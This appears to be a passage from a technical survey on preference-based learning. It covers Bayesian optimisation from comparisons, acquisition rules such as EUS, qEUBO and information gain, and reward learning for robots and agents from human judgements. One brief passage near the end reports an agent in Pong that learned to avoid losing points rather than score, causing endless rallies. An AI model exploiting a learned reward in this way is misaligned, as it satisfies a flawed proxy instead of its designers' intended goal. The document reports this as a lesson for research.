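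"I cannot tell" differs from a tie, since the person may have missed a large difference. A program that treats it as a tie will wrongly infer that the options are nearly equal. If people can't give this answer, they have to guess, and the program treats the guess as a preference. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey results change dramatically when "I don't know" is one of the choices. Response times may also help to separate the two cases. Xing used data from a visual task to illustrate how response times and eye movements can add information to the choices.

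When attention is low, halving it means the learner needs about four times as many answers to work out which of two options is better. Helping people notice the differences between options may therefore be more useful than choosing questions more cleverly.

Questions late in a long session are less valuable if people become careless as they tire. Suppose tiredness lowers g from 5 to 2.5. The EVOI of comparing x1 with x4 then falls from 0.286 to 0.237, a loss of about a sixth. For x2 and x3, which are much more alike, it falls from 0.052 to 0.014, a loss of almost three quarters. If people are likely to tire, the learner should therefore save its clearest comparisons for the end, or use easy questions throughout, as some robot-learning methods do.

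People also differ in how reliable they are. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) warn in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated utilities. Some of the methods they review give each person their own version of g and jointly choose the question and who answers it. An expert's time may cost more, but one reliable answer to a difficult comparison can be as useful as several careless ones.

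## Bayesian optimisation from comparisons

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation gets a number from every experiment, but some things people want to optimise produce no number. For example, nobody can measure how closely animated smoke matches what an artist has in mind, but the artist can easily say which of two animations comes closer. Preferential Bayesian optimisation uses only such comparisons. The belief about the utility function still starts as a Gaussian process, but the program fits it to people's choices instead of measurements.

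Comparisons reveal only differences in utility, since adding 1 to every option's utility would not change any answer. The program has to approximate the posterior distribution over utilities after each answer, as with any Gaussian process fitted to comparisons.

### Finding the right smoke

*A Bayesian Interactive Optimization Approach to Procedural Animation Design* (Brochu, Brochu and de Freitas, 2010) describes a tool for animators. Its smoke model had 12 parameters, such as the size and speed of the vortex rings. The tool shows four short animations with different parameter values, and the user says which they prefer. The program then updates its estimate of the user's preferences and picks the next four animations by expected improvement (EI). It takes the option with the highest EI, reduces the uncertainty around it as if the user had already judged it, and repeats the search until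 it has four. It can do this before the user judges the new options because, in its approximation, the uncertainty depends only on which options it has shown.

The researchers preferred choices to numerical ratings. People use a scale differently from one another, shift their standards during a session and judge later examples against the first ones they saw. To test this, the researchers showed users a target animation and asked them to find it, with four parameters free to vary:

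| Method | Sessions | Rounds | Animations viewed | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, smoothness set by an expert | 20 | 12.4 | 22.7 | 0.44 |
| Pairs, smoothness learned from earlier sessions | 20 | 8.5 | 14.4 | 0.36 |
| Ratings of one animation at a time | 20 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 0.31 |
| Preferences among four | 30 | 7.6 | 24.9 | 0.22 |

The error is the distance between the user's final parameter values and those of the target. Galleries of four gave the lowest error, and pairs required the fewest animations. Users who gave ratings had to view twice as many animations as users who compared pairs under the better model, but the ratings group's final error was no worse. Errors also varied widely between sessions, so the main argument against ratings is the extra effort they require.

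The second row of the table shows the value of learning from earlier users. A single session has too few answers to estimate how smoothly the utility varies with each parameter, so the program carried its estimates over from one session to the next. In another test, it also learned which kinds of smoke people tend to want. Users looking for an animation of their own then needed 6.5 rounds instead of 11.25. But the 15 sessions that used what the program had learned about these preferences all came after the 15 that didn't, so practice may explain part of the gain.

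With all 12 parameters free, beginners with only sliders became so frustrated that the researchers stopped after three sessions. Beginners with both the gallery and the sliders finished in about five rounds, with an error of 1.23. An expert using only sliders reached an error of 0.91 but needed 28 rounds. *Generative Melody Composition with Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization* (Zhou, Koyama and colleagues, 2020) applied a similar method to music. Users pick the best of several melodies from a generative model whose controls are too numerous and obscure to adjust by hand.

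### Modelling the contest

The name "preferential Bayesian optimisation" comes from *Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (González, Dai and colleagues, 2017). The paper uses a Gaussian process to describe pairs of options, and the logistic model to turn the difference in utility within a pair into a probability of winning. An option's score is the average probability that it beats an option drawn at random, and the best option has the highest score.

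Their most successful rule, dueling Thompson sampling, draws one complete function at random from the belief and picks the option with the highest score under that function. It then pairs this option with the one against which its chance of winning is most uncertain. Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule does not keep repeating a comparison between two equally good options, because a few comparisons are enough to establish that the chance is 50%.

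Bayesian optimisation from comparisons builds on dueling bandits, a problem that Yue and Joachims studied in 2009. A learner repeatedly picks two options from a finite list, sees which one wins, and tries to find the best. Many algorithms estimate a table of winning probabilities through noisy sorting or tournaments, without assuming that similar options have similar utilities. They usually aim to limit cumulative regret, counting the regret from both options in each pair. This suits a website whose visitors see both versions. But a list of 1,000 options has 499,500 pairs, so these methods work best when the list is short.

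González and colleagues tested how much the Gaussian process helps. On a grid of about 1,000 options, a bandit algorithm called Sparring had to try every option before it began to improve, and it had still not quite converged after 4,000 comparisons. Dueling Thompson sampling used 200 comparisons. It also gave the best results of six methods across four artificial functions of one or two variables. An earlier EI method by Brochu did poorly, which González and colleagues attributed to greedy choices and a badly calibrated model. Their own approach takes a lot of computation when there are more variables, because a pair has twice as many variables as an option and each score is an average over the whole range of options.

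### Expected improvement picks the best challenger

Suppose the program has decided to show the incumbent, whose utility f* it knows, and needs a challenger x. If the person takes the better of the two, the expected utility of selection (EUS) is the average of max(f*, f(x)). We can write this maximum as the incumbent's utility plus any improvement on it:

max(f*, f(x)) = f* + max(f(x) − f*, 0)

Taking the average over the belief gives

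EUS(incumbent, x) = f* + EI(x)

Since f* is the same for every challenger, the challenger with the highest EI also gives the pair with the highest EUS. In the earlier example, the incumbent was worth 1, option A had a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 0.1, and option B had a mean of 0.8 and a spread of 0.6. Pairing the incumbent with A gives an EUS of 1 + 0.108 = 1.108, and pairing it with B gives 1 + 0.153 = 1.153. B is therefore the best challenger under both EI, which engineers developed for measurements, and EUS, which comes from the study of product recommendations.

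In 2014, Nielsen and colleagues used a rule of this type to adjust hearing aids. Their program kept the setting the user had just preferred and added the one with the highest EI relative to it.

When the program has only comparisons, it never knows the incumbent's utility exactly. The formula for two uncertain options is still short. Let their means be m₁ and m₂, their spreads s₁ and s₂, and the correlation between their utilities r. The difference between the utilities has mean Δ = m₁ − m₂ and variance

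σ² = s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂

Writing the better option as the second one plus any improvement on it, as before, gives

EUS = m₂ + ΔΦ(Δ/σ) + σφ(Δ/σ)

If the second option has no uncertainty, s₂ is zero, σ equals s₁, and the formula reduces to f* + EI. Now suppose the incumbent's utility has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.3, and the challenger is B. The result depends on the correlation:

| Correlation | σ | EUS |
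|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 1.080 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 1.179 |
| −0.8 | 0.86 | 1.252 |

Being able to choose between the incumbent and B adds little when their values have a strong positive correlation, because the incumbent tends to be good whenever B is. The choice adds more when the correlation is negative, because one tends to be good when the other disappoints. For two options with the same mean, the same spread s and correlation r, the formula simplifies to the mean plus 0.56 s√(1 − r). Near-duplicates have a correlation close to 1, so pairing them adds almost nothing to the mean.

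Answers also create correlation between the options' utilities. If two utilities start out independent with equal means and spreads, one error-free comparison raises their correlation to 0.47, because the answer narrows down the difference between them but gives no information about their average.

The best pair need not contain the incumbent. If A and B are independent, showing them together has an EUS of 1.222, compared with 1.153 for the known incumbent and B. Fixing one option and adding the best challenger therefore only approximates choosing the best pair.

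### Choosing every option in the query

Lin and colleagues proposed choosing both options together, by the expected utility of the best option (EUBO). Astudillo and colleagues extended the rule to queries with q options and called it qEUBO:

qEUBO(x₁, …, x_q) = E[max(f(x₁), …, f(x_q))]

qEUBO is the EUS of a recommendation set when people make no mistakes, applied to options that can vary continuously. Viappiani and Boutilier's theorem carries over, with the same proof by replacement, so a query that maximises qEUBO is one-step optimal if answers are error-free. To ensure that a best pair exists, Lin and colleagues also require the range of options to be closed and bounded, and the means and covariances to vary continuously.

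The theorem saves even more work here than for a catalogue, because finding the best recommendation in a continuous range is itself an optimisation problem. For pairs, qEUBO needs only the formula above. For larger sets, the program draws a sample of utility functions, averages the highest utility in the set over that sample, and moves the options in the direction that raises the average.

qEUBO ignores mistakes when it chooses a query, although the program does allow for them when it updates its belief. Viappiani and Boutilier's version of EUS instead uses the option that a fallible person would actually pick, so the two rules can choose different sets. For logistic mistakes, qEUBO's possible loss has the same kind of limit as in the previous section.

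The earlier guarantee for long sessions, that expected simple regret after n queries falls faster than 1/n, covers pairs from a finite list. The belief and the response model must meet three conditions:

1. No two options have exactly the same utility.
2. The person picks the better option with a probability that always stays above some fixed number greater than one half.
3. The expected gain from replacing one option with another stays within fixed multiples of the probability that the replacement is better.

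Logistic answers satisfy these conditions if the difference in utility between any two options lies between two fixed positive numbers. A Gaussian process belief also satisfies them if no option's utility is an exact function of the others' and people make mistakes at a constant rate.

The proof tracks the learner's uncertainty about the complete ranking of the options. On average, each answer reduces the entropy of the ranking by at least a constant times the probability that the current favourite is not the best option. The entropy starts at a finite value and cannot fall below zero, so these probabilities have a finite sum over all rounds. Expected regret is at most a constant times the same probability. Since expected regret also never rises as answers accumulate, it must fall faster than 1/n. The rule is not defined in terms of information, but it works because its questions keep providing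 information about the ranking. The constants get worse as the number of options grows, and the theorem does not cover a continuous range of options.

### Why batch expected improvement can stall

A common alternative is batch EI, which scores a set by the expected improvement of its best member over the incumbent, the option with the highest predicted mean among those already shown. Batch EI counts any shortfall as zero. This makes sense when engineers run experiments in parallel, because they can always go back to the incumbent. But a person answering a choice query can pick only from the options on the screen, which may not include the incumbent.

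Astudillo and colleagues proved that a program using this rule can fail to find the best option however many questions it asks. Take a café whose house coffee has a known utility of 0. The café is considering two new coffees. With a probability of 30% both are better, one worth 1 and the other 0.5. Otherwise both are worse, one worth −0.5 and the other −1. In either case the two new coffees are equally likely to be in either order. The two rules score the possible comparisons as follows:

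| Comparison | Batch EI | EUS |
|---|---|---|
| New coffee against new coffee | 0.300 | −0.050 |
| House coffee against a new coffee | 0.225 | 0.225 |

Batch EI picks the two new coffees. The answer helps to show which of them is better, but not whether either beats the house coffee, so the house coffee remains the best recommendation. If customers sometimes make mistakes, the order of the new coffees never becomes completely certain, so the pair keeps the highest score and the program keeps asking about it. Its expected regret stays at 0.3. The EUS rule first compares the house coffee with a new one. If the customer makes no mistakes, the rule finds the best coffee after at most two questions.

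Measuring the incumbent again when its value is already well known would be a waste in ordinary Bayesian optimisation, but when the data are comparisons, showing it again is one of the main ways to find out whether another option is better.

Early in a search, the incumbent's predicted utility is usually low, so almost any set contains something better and the two rules choose similar queries. Their choices differ more later. Astudillo and colleagues tested this on a function of seven variables after giving the program many comparisons between one good option and random ones. Batch EI hardly improved from there, while qEUBO made steady progress. Companies are often in this position, since they usually want to improve on a product whose performance they already know well.

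### Six simulated problems

Astudillo and colleagues also compared the rules on three artificial functions of six or seven variables and three problems based on real data. The real-data problems were the design of a car cab (seven variables), people's tastes in sushi (four) and an animation of fire (five). For the fire problem, people had compared 100 random pairs of animations, and the researchers used a model fitted to their answers as the true utility function. Each run began with four random queries per variable, and the rule then selected 150 more. The researchers repeated each test 50 times, or 100 times for sushi and fire.

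With two options per query, qEUBO had the lowest regret on five of the six problems, all but the car cab. Batch EI was second best overall, followed by a batch form of Thompson sampling. A rule that maximises information gain about the best option did significantly worse than qEUBO. qEUBO's lead was largest when mistakes were rare, which is consistent with the noise bound, but it remained ahead when simulated users got 30% of the comparisons between very good options wrong.

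Showing four options instead of two reduced regret faster for every rule the researchers tested this way, and qEUBO seemed to benefit most. Going from four to six helped much less. An earlier study by Siivola and colleagues had found little benefit from showing more than two. These results are measured per query and don't account for the effort each query takes. Someone who picks the best of four has to examine twice as many options as someone who chooses between two, and in effect answers three comparisons instead of one.

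qEUBO took an average of 7 to 12 seconds to select a query, depending on the problem, compared with 6 to 9 seconds for batch EI and 13 to 25 for the information-gain rule. People take about as long to answer. In five pilot studies with data scientists and engineers at Meta, Lin and colleagues found average response times of 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison, with about 10% of the answers wrong. To avoid a wait between questions, a program can work out the best next query for each possible answer while the person is deciding.

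In their own simulations, Lin and colleagues asked only about outcomes that seemed achievable. For each question, their program drew a random function from its probabilistic model of the experiments and showed the person the pair of outcomes with the highest EUS among those possible under that function. BALD, the information-gain rule, did nearly as well when it chose from the same achievable outcomes. EUS did worse when the program could ask about any outcome within broad limits, which suggests that the choice of candidates mattered at least as much as the choice of rule.

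In the simulations, asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well for the EUS-based rules as spreading them over three sessions. An engineer could therefore answer them all in about 15 minutes and leave the rest to the program.

### Guarantees for continuous options

Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, proved that finding a nearly optimal option takes a number of comparisons of the same order as the number of noisy measurements in ordinary Bayesian optimisation. Two studies from 2024 had given weaker bounds on cumulative regret over T comparisons. The bounds depend on Γ, the largest information gain that T comparisons can provide under the chosen covariance function. The last column gives their growth for five variables and a smoothness of ν = 2.5, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

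| Study | Bound on cumulative regret | Growth in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | (ΓT)^(3/4) | T^1.125 |
| Pásztor and colleagues, 2024 | κ²Γ√T | T |
| Kayal and colleagues, 2025 | √(ΓT) | T^0.75 |

Cumulative regret cannot grow faster than T, so the first two bounds guarantee nothing in this example. Under the new bound, halving the average regret takes 16 times as many comparisons, the same factor as for EI with noisy measurements of an equally smooth function.

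The constant κ in the second bound reflects how little one learns from a lopsided comparison. When one option is far better, the person almost always picks it, so the answers hardly depend on how much better it is. If utilities range from −5 to 5, κ is above 22,000, and the bound contains its square. Kayal and colleagues remove κ from the leading term with an algorithm that works in rounds. In each round, the algorithm repeatedly asks about the pair whose difference in utility is most uncertain, then discards every option that is unlikely to be the best. The remaining options become more alike in utility, so lopsided comparisons disappear.

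With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, the first round has 100 and the second has 1,000, and the algorithm discards nothing until a round ends. This is practical for a website with many visitors but not for one person. The match with ordinary measurements is also partly informal, because the known lower limit for measurements assumes a different distribution of errors. In tests on artificial functions and on 275 restaurants with utilities taken from Yelp ratings, the algorithm had lower regret than the one from Pásztor and colleagues.

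Other researchers have replaced the Gaussian process with a neural network. *Neural Dueling Bandits* (2024) gives a regret analysis for this case, although Kayal and colleagues note that its bound still depends on κ.

### Learned query policies

*PABBO*, the neural network trained on artificial functions to choose queries, was on average about 12 times faster than the fastest rule based on a Gaussian process in five synthetic tests. It had the lowest or second-lowest simple regret in each. On three tasks tuning machine-learning models, it came first on average, just ahead of a version of batch EI that accounts for uncertainty about the incumbent.

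The results were less clear on data about people's tastes. The network came second on a set of 85 sweets and third on 100 kinds of sushi, and every method's results varied widely between runs. qEUBO was also tested, but *PABBO* names the adjusted batch EI and an information-gain rule as the closest competitors on these data. Both had done worse than qEUBO on sushi in Astudillo and colleagues' tests, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of the test. The network also needs a lot of practice data, and each number of variables needs its own network.

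*Efficient Adaptive Data Acquisition via Pretrained Belief Representations* (2026) offers some evidence that learning to choose queries helps in itself, though it used measured values rather than comparisons. Its learned policy had the lowest regret on a standard set of tuning problems, and its lead appeared within the first ten queries. One of the methods it beat used the same pretrained model for predictions but chose queries by EI.

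All these recent tests used recorded data or simulated answers. The sushi scores in *PABBO*, for example, are averages over many people, so the simulated user has a steadier and more typical taste than any one customer is likely to have. The much older live trials by Brochu and colleagues compared types of question and ways of setting up the model. None used qEUBO, so they can't show whether real users would notice the difference between EI and qEUBO.

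## Choosing which behaviours to show a person

Reinforcement learning trains a robot or simulated agent by trial and error to earn a high numerical reward. But many goals are hard to express as a reward function. A person who cannot write a formula for considerate driving, or demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints, may still recognise the better of two attempts. In reward learning, a program estimates the reward function from such judgements. The options are behaviours, the utility function is the reward function, and a person usually answers a query by comparing two behaviours.

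Unlike a shop, a robot has no catalogue. It must learn to produce a behaviour before anyone can judge it.

### APRIL

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, wanted to train swarms of robots. A person can judge what a swarm does but can't say what each robot should do. Their algorithm repeats three steps:

1. The robot demonstrates a new behaviour, the challenger.
2. An expert says whether it is better than the incumbent, the best behaviour so far.
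3. The program updates its model of the expert's utility function and searches for the next challenger.

For the third step, Akrour and colleagues drew on all three fields. They discuss the expected improvement of Jones and colleagues, which they call expected global improvement, and Dasgupta's splitting index. The criterion itself comes from Viappiani and Boutilier's work on recommendation sets. It is the expected utility of selection (EUS) of the challenger and the incumbent:

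EUS = P(challenger wins) × its average utility where it wins + P(incumbent wins) × its average utility where it wins

Suppose the incumbent is worth 0.5 under every hypothesis. A cautious challenger is worth 0.55 under half of the hypotheses and 0.45 under the rest, so its EUS is 0.5 × 0.55 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.525. A bold challenger is worth 0.9 under 30% of the hypotheses and 0.1 under the rest, so its EUS is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.62. The splitting rule selects the cautious challenger because it divides the hypotheses evenly, while maximising EUS selects the bold one because it beats the incumbent by a larger margin when it wins.

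Akrour and colleagues describe the splitting index as the relative size of the smaller half of the version space, which is how the greedy splitting rule scores a single query. Dasgupta's index instead describes a whole set of hypotheses, and it counts pairs of hypotheses that differ by more than a chosen amount.

The program could not compute EUS exactly, for two reasons. First, the robot's controller is a neural network, and a small change in its weights can change the behaviour completely, so the program has to run a controller to find out what it does. Second, averaging over all the utility functions that fit the expert's answers is too slow, because a utility function has one weight for each of many states. The program finds these states by clustering the sensor and motor readings, and it describes a behaviour by the share of time the robot spends in each state.

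APRIL replaces each average with a single utility function. It adds "the challenger is better" to the expert's answers and finds the weights w⁺ that fit them with the widest margin, using a support vector machine. It then does the same for "the incumbent is better" to get w⁻. The fitting procedure minimises a quantity F, which is larger when the margin is narrower, so APRIL uses 1/F as a rough measure of each half's probability:

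score = (utility of the challenger under w⁺)/F(w⁺) + (utility of the incumbent under w⁻)/F(w⁻)

The program averages this score over several runs of the challenger. In a test on 1,000 artificial options with 10 to 100 attributes, the approximation did nearly as well as an estimate of EUS from 10,000 sampled utility functions. Random selection caught up as the number of attributes grew.

Akrour and colleagues then tried the full algorithm on two standard problems with simulated experts, averaging over 101 runs:

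| | Mountain car | Cancer treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive a car to the top of a hill | Set a drug's dose over 12 months |
| What the expert prefers | Reaching the top sooner, or getting closer to it | A lower total of tumour size and toxicity at the end |
| Weights in the controller | 37 | 397 |
| Rounds needed by inverse reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 |
| Rounds needed by APRIL | 15 | 15 |

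Inverse reinforcement learning inferred a reward function from an expert's demonstration, whereas APRIL had only one yes-or-no answer per round. CMA-ES, a general-purpose optimiser, did not catch up on either problem in the rounds available. About fifteen comparisons can therefore be enough to learn a simple task. Neither test included a version of APRIL that chose challengers at random, so we can't tell how much the choice of challenger contributed.

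### Experts who make mistakes

APRIL made no allowance for wrong answers. Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, in *Interactive Robot Education*, added a response model in 2013. If the two behaviours differ in utility by z, the chance of a mistake falls in a straight line from one half at z = 0 to zero at some threshold. The program doesn't know the threshold and treats it as equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and M. Averaging over it gives

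P(the better behaviour wins) = 1/2 + (z/2M)(1 + ln(M/z))

for z between 0 and M. With this model, the EUS of the best pair is at most M/19.6 below the expected posterior utility of the best question. The loss is greatest when z is about 0.28M, where the expert is wrong 18% of the time.

One of the two behaviours is always the incumbent. This can rule out the best pair, but the expert remembers the incumbent, so they only have to watch one new demonstration. To find a challenger, the program draws a plausible utility function and uses reinforcement learning to find the best behaviour for it. It then averages all the utility functions under which this behaviour beats the incumbent, finds the best behaviour for that average, and repeats. The method resembles Viappiani and Boutilier's query iteration, but uses reinforcement learning instead of searching a catalogue.

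The researchers acted as experts for a small wheeled robot that had to drive up to another robot. In all five runs, it reached the goal after five answers. A wrong answer in one run led the robot astray, but it recovered after the next answer.

In a simulation, a fairly reliable expert made more mistakes when the program modelled the expert as unreliable. The program learned slowly and kept showing poor behaviours, which are hard to compare. A wrong response model can therefore make the answers worse. *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) reported the same effect. With simulated experts, its program needed an average of two answers to balance a pole and 15 to ride a bicycle. An earlier method needed about 20 for the bicycle.

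### Rating a robot's grasps

A comparison conveys at most one bit. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) preferred numerical ratings in *Active Reward Learning*. They cited psychological experiments in which people could convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied in one respect. They modelled the reward as a Gaussian process with measurement error because ratings are noisy, and this let them use the standard rules of Bayesian optimisation.

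The robot practises with the current estimate of the reward function and asks an expert for ratings only occasionally. After each round of practice, the program uses an acquisition function to pick one of the behaviours the robot has already produced. If the expert has already rated that behaviour, the program doesn't request a rating. Otherwise, it requests one only if its uncertainty about the reward is more than a chosen multiple of the expected rating error.

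On a simulated arm with five joints, the acquisition functions led to similar final performance but required very different numbers of questions. The upper confidence bound required the most. Probability of improvement required the fewest and had slightly worse final performance than the others. Its greedy selection may have done little harm because the learning algorithm was already exploring new movements. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation, which searched the arm's 100 control parameters directly and needed a rating for every attempt, had not found a good solution after 50 ratings.

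Daniel and colleagues therefore used probability of improvement on a real robot hand that had to lift a 350-gram box without tilting it, using only the forces at its fingertips. The robot learned to do this in all three trials of 150 attempts each, with 6, 12 and 27 ratings. In the third trial a thumb joint failed, and the program requested more ratings while the robot learned a different grip. With the reward function from the first trial, the robot also learned to grasp a pestle with no new ratings. With a simple hand-written reward function based on the same forces, it learned to lift the box but not to keep it level.

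These trials used few questions, but they did not test ratings against comparisons. In Brochu and colleagues' earlier animation study, ratings took people more effort than comparisons.

### Volume removal and questions people cannot answer

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) returned to comparisons and applied them to simulated driving. The program designs two complete manoeuvres that the car could physically perform, instead of choosing them from a list. It looks for the pair where the person's answer should remove the most "volume" from the set of possible reward functions. This method learned the reward function faster than random questions or a method that did not design its own questions.

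To see how volume removal works, give the current belief a total weight of 1. When the person gives answer a, the program multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by the probability that it assigned to a. The total that remains is P(a), the overall probability of that answer, so the expected weight removed is

Σ P(a)(1 − P(a)) = 1 − Σ P(a)²

For a comparison whose two answers have probabilities p and 1 − p, this quantity is 2p(1 − p). If people answer without error, it equals the shrinkage in Dasgupta's proof. If they make mistakes, it still depends only on how unpredictable the answer is, so it ranks comparisons exactly as uncertainty sampling does.

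Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal can give a useless question the highest possible score. With k possible answers, the sum of the squared probabilities is at least 1/k, which it reaches when all the answers are equally likely, so no query can score above 1 − 1/k. If the program shows k identical behaviours, the person picks each with probability 1/k, and the query reaches that maximum. (The printed proof averages the squares over the hypotheses instead of squaring the averages, but identical behaviours reach the maximum either way.) Volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best query usually stopped at a local maximum before reaching a useless query like this.

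Nearly identical behaviours are almost as bad. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a robot that wants to know how fast to reach for a plate. The ideal speed is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10 metres per second, and volume removal may ask the person to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose utility falls by 1 for each metre per second away from the ideal, and the person answers according to the logistic model with g = 1. Three possible questions then compare as follows:

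| Speeds shown | Volume removed | Information gain | Chance of picking the worse speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.5 | 0 bits | – |
| 4.9 and 5.1 | 0.5 | 0.007 bits | 45% |
| 2.5 and 7.5 | 0.5 | 0.74 bits | 7% |

All three answers are equally hard for the program to predict, but information gain favours the question that the person can answer reliably.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks, including driving and a robot arm that reaches past obstacles, with 100 simulated users. Information gain learned the reward function faster on every task. The simulated users gave far fewer wrong answers to its questions than to those from volume removal, and slightly fewer than to random questions. Allowing users to answer "about equal" improved volume removal, since identical behaviours no longer get the highest score, but information gain still did better.

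They also tested the rules on 15 people in the two simulations and 12 with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question. People rated the questions from information gain as easier on all three tasks. In both simulations, they also reported fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart with information gain, and preferred the final behaviour learned with it. This is rare evidence from real users that the selection rule matters. But the study didn't compare either rule with randomly chosen questions, so it shows only that information gain beat a rule with a known fault.

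The theory behind the method is less secure. Bıyık and colleagues argued that greedy selection by information gain comes close to the best sequence of questions, but Bıyık and others later wrote that no guarantee is known for this rule. Bıyık and colleagues also subtracted from each question's information gain a penalty for asking it, measured in the same units. They claimed that the program should stop exactly when no question's information gain exceeds its penalty, but their proof assumes that the program fixes the remaining questions in advance.

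A program that waits for each answer can sometimes do better by continuing when the rule would have it stop. For example, suppose the shop is 90% sure that its customer prefers light laptops, and customers answer correctly 90% of the time. One question yields 0.211 bits on average, which is less than the penalty of 0.25 per question, so under the rule the shop would stop. But there is a 0.18 probability that the customer answers "powerful", which would leave the shop evenly divided. Repeating the question would then yield 0.531 bits on average, provided that any errors are independent. If the shop asks once, and repeats the question only after that answer, its expected net gain is 0.211 − 0.25 + 0.18 × (0.531 − 0.25) = 0.012, slightly better than the zero from stopping.

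### Learning only what changes behaviour

Many different reward functions lead to the same behaviour, and a program that maximises information gain can waste questions on telling them apart. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) describes several attempts to avoid this. In 2020, Wilde and colleagues proposed finding the two plausible reward functions for which mistaking one for the other would hurt performance most, and showing the person the best behaviour for each. This method found the best behaviour faster than information gain did. Like a good recommendation set, each pair contains the favourites of two plausible users. However, the program must be able to work out the best behaviour for any reward function, which is slow for most robots.

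Another approach is to ask about reward functions directly. In active inverse reward design, which Mindermann and colleagues proposed in 2018, a designer chooses between candidate reward functions according to the behaviour each would produce in a training environment.

Ellis and colleagues let the designer decide which differences matter. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree. Ideally, the program would choose the question that leads to the best agreement between its estimate and the true reward function. The true one is unknown, so a second draw from the belief stands in for it:

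score(q) = Σ P(a) E[f(w, w′) | a]

Here w and w′ are independent draws from the belief after answer a. The program doesn't need a new sample for every possible answer. It can reweight a single sample from the current belief, because the score also equals

Σ E[P(a | w) P(a | w′) f(w, w′)] / P(a)

where the average is over the current belief.

The laptop shop shows the difference this makes. Let the disagreement between two types of customer be the utility that one loses by getting the other's favourite laptop, and let f be minus that loss. Before any question, the average loss is 0.317. With error-free answers, the questions compare as follows:

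| Question | Information gain | Average loss after the answer | Expected value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A comparison that isolates the editor | 0.918 bits | 0.068 | 0.297 |
| A comparison that isolates the traveller | 0.918 bits | 0.091 | 0.285 |
| "Are you the balanced user?" | 0.918 bits | 0.317 | 0 |

The new score ranks the questions in the same order as the expected value of information. The two measures differ because the new score compares random draws from the belief, while the expected value of information assumes that the shop makes the best recommendation it can.

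Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f. One checks whether two reward functions predict the same answers to comparisons, and another whether they rank a set of behaviours similarly. The third is the EPIC distance, which ignores changes to a reward function that don't alter the best behaviour. In each test, the program learned a reward function in one setting and applied it in another. For example, it asked about the movements of one model of robot arm, but a different model would feed the patient, so it could concentrate on the differences that would matter for the second arm.

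The new scores did better than information gain in all three tests, by up to 85% on the researchers' measures. But matching the score to the goal did not always help. In a test on written comments, the version based on predicted answers eventually did better than the version based on rankings, even when the researchers measured success by rankings. The researchers simulated all the answers, about 95% of which agreed with the true reward function. Every test involved a change of setting, which information gain does not account for, so the advantage may be smaller when a robot works in the setting where it learned.

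In *Active Reward Learning with a Novel Acquisition Function*, Daniel, Kroemer and colleagues (2015) also introduced an alternative to the standard rules, called expected policy divergence. They tested it on a real robot that had to swing up a pendulum.

### Neural reward models

Most of these methods learn a short list of weights on features that an engineer has chosen. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the list with a neural network that computes the reward from what the agent observes and does. People compared clips one or two seconds long. They could also answer that two clips were equally good or that they couldn't compare them, and the program discarded the pairs they couldn't compare. It used the logistic model but assumed that 10% of answers were random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when the difference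 is obvious.

To choose questions, the program trained an ensemble of three networks on different samples of the answers. It drew ten times as many pairs of clips as it needed, had each network predict the person's choice, and asked about the pairs whose predictions varied most. If all three networks give each clip a 50% chance of being chosen, the variation is zero, so the rule avoids asking about identical behaviours.

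With 700 human answers per task, the agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward on a set of simulated robotics tasks. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 answers, collected in less than an hour. It is unclear whether careful selection of questions was responsible for this success. Christiano and colleagues repeated the training with randomly chosen questions, using simulated answers and three to five runs per task. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement gave worse results than choosing at random. They call the rule a crude approximation and, citing APRIL, say that the program would ideally select questions by their expected value of information.

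The timing of the questions had a clearer effect. When the program asked all its questions at the start of training, the agent later reached situations that the reward model had not been trained on. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Asking fewer questions would also have saved little money in these experiments. For an Atari game, 5,000 answers cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

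Disagreement within an ensemble has remained the most common rule for neural reward models. A full belief over the weights is usually too large to handle: a normal distribution over 5,000 weights needs a covariance matrix with 25 million entries. The belief that Zhou and Biyik keep over only 200 numbers, z, reduces this to 40,000. The weights of the whole network are

θ = Az + θ₀

To find θ₀ and A, the program first trains the network in the ordinary way on a few answers. The final weights become θ₀, and the main directions in which the weights moved during training become the columns of A. If there are no answers yet, random directions often work well enough, although they may need more than 200 numbers to match the usual method.

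After each comparison, the program updates the belief with an extended Kalman filter, a method engineers use to track moving objects. The filter approximates the response model by a straight line near the current estimate, so the belief stays a normal distribution and the update has an exact formula. The program doesn't have to retrain on earlier answers, which explains most of its speed advantage over ensembles.

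The method also did well when it chose its questions at random, so part of its success comes from the way it represents the belief. In a calibration test on one task, its predicted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than those of the other four methods, although an ensemble did better on a second measure that also rewards confident, correct predictions. Zhou and Biyik also obtained promising results with camera images and recordings of real robots, but they don't know whether the method will work for much larger reward models.

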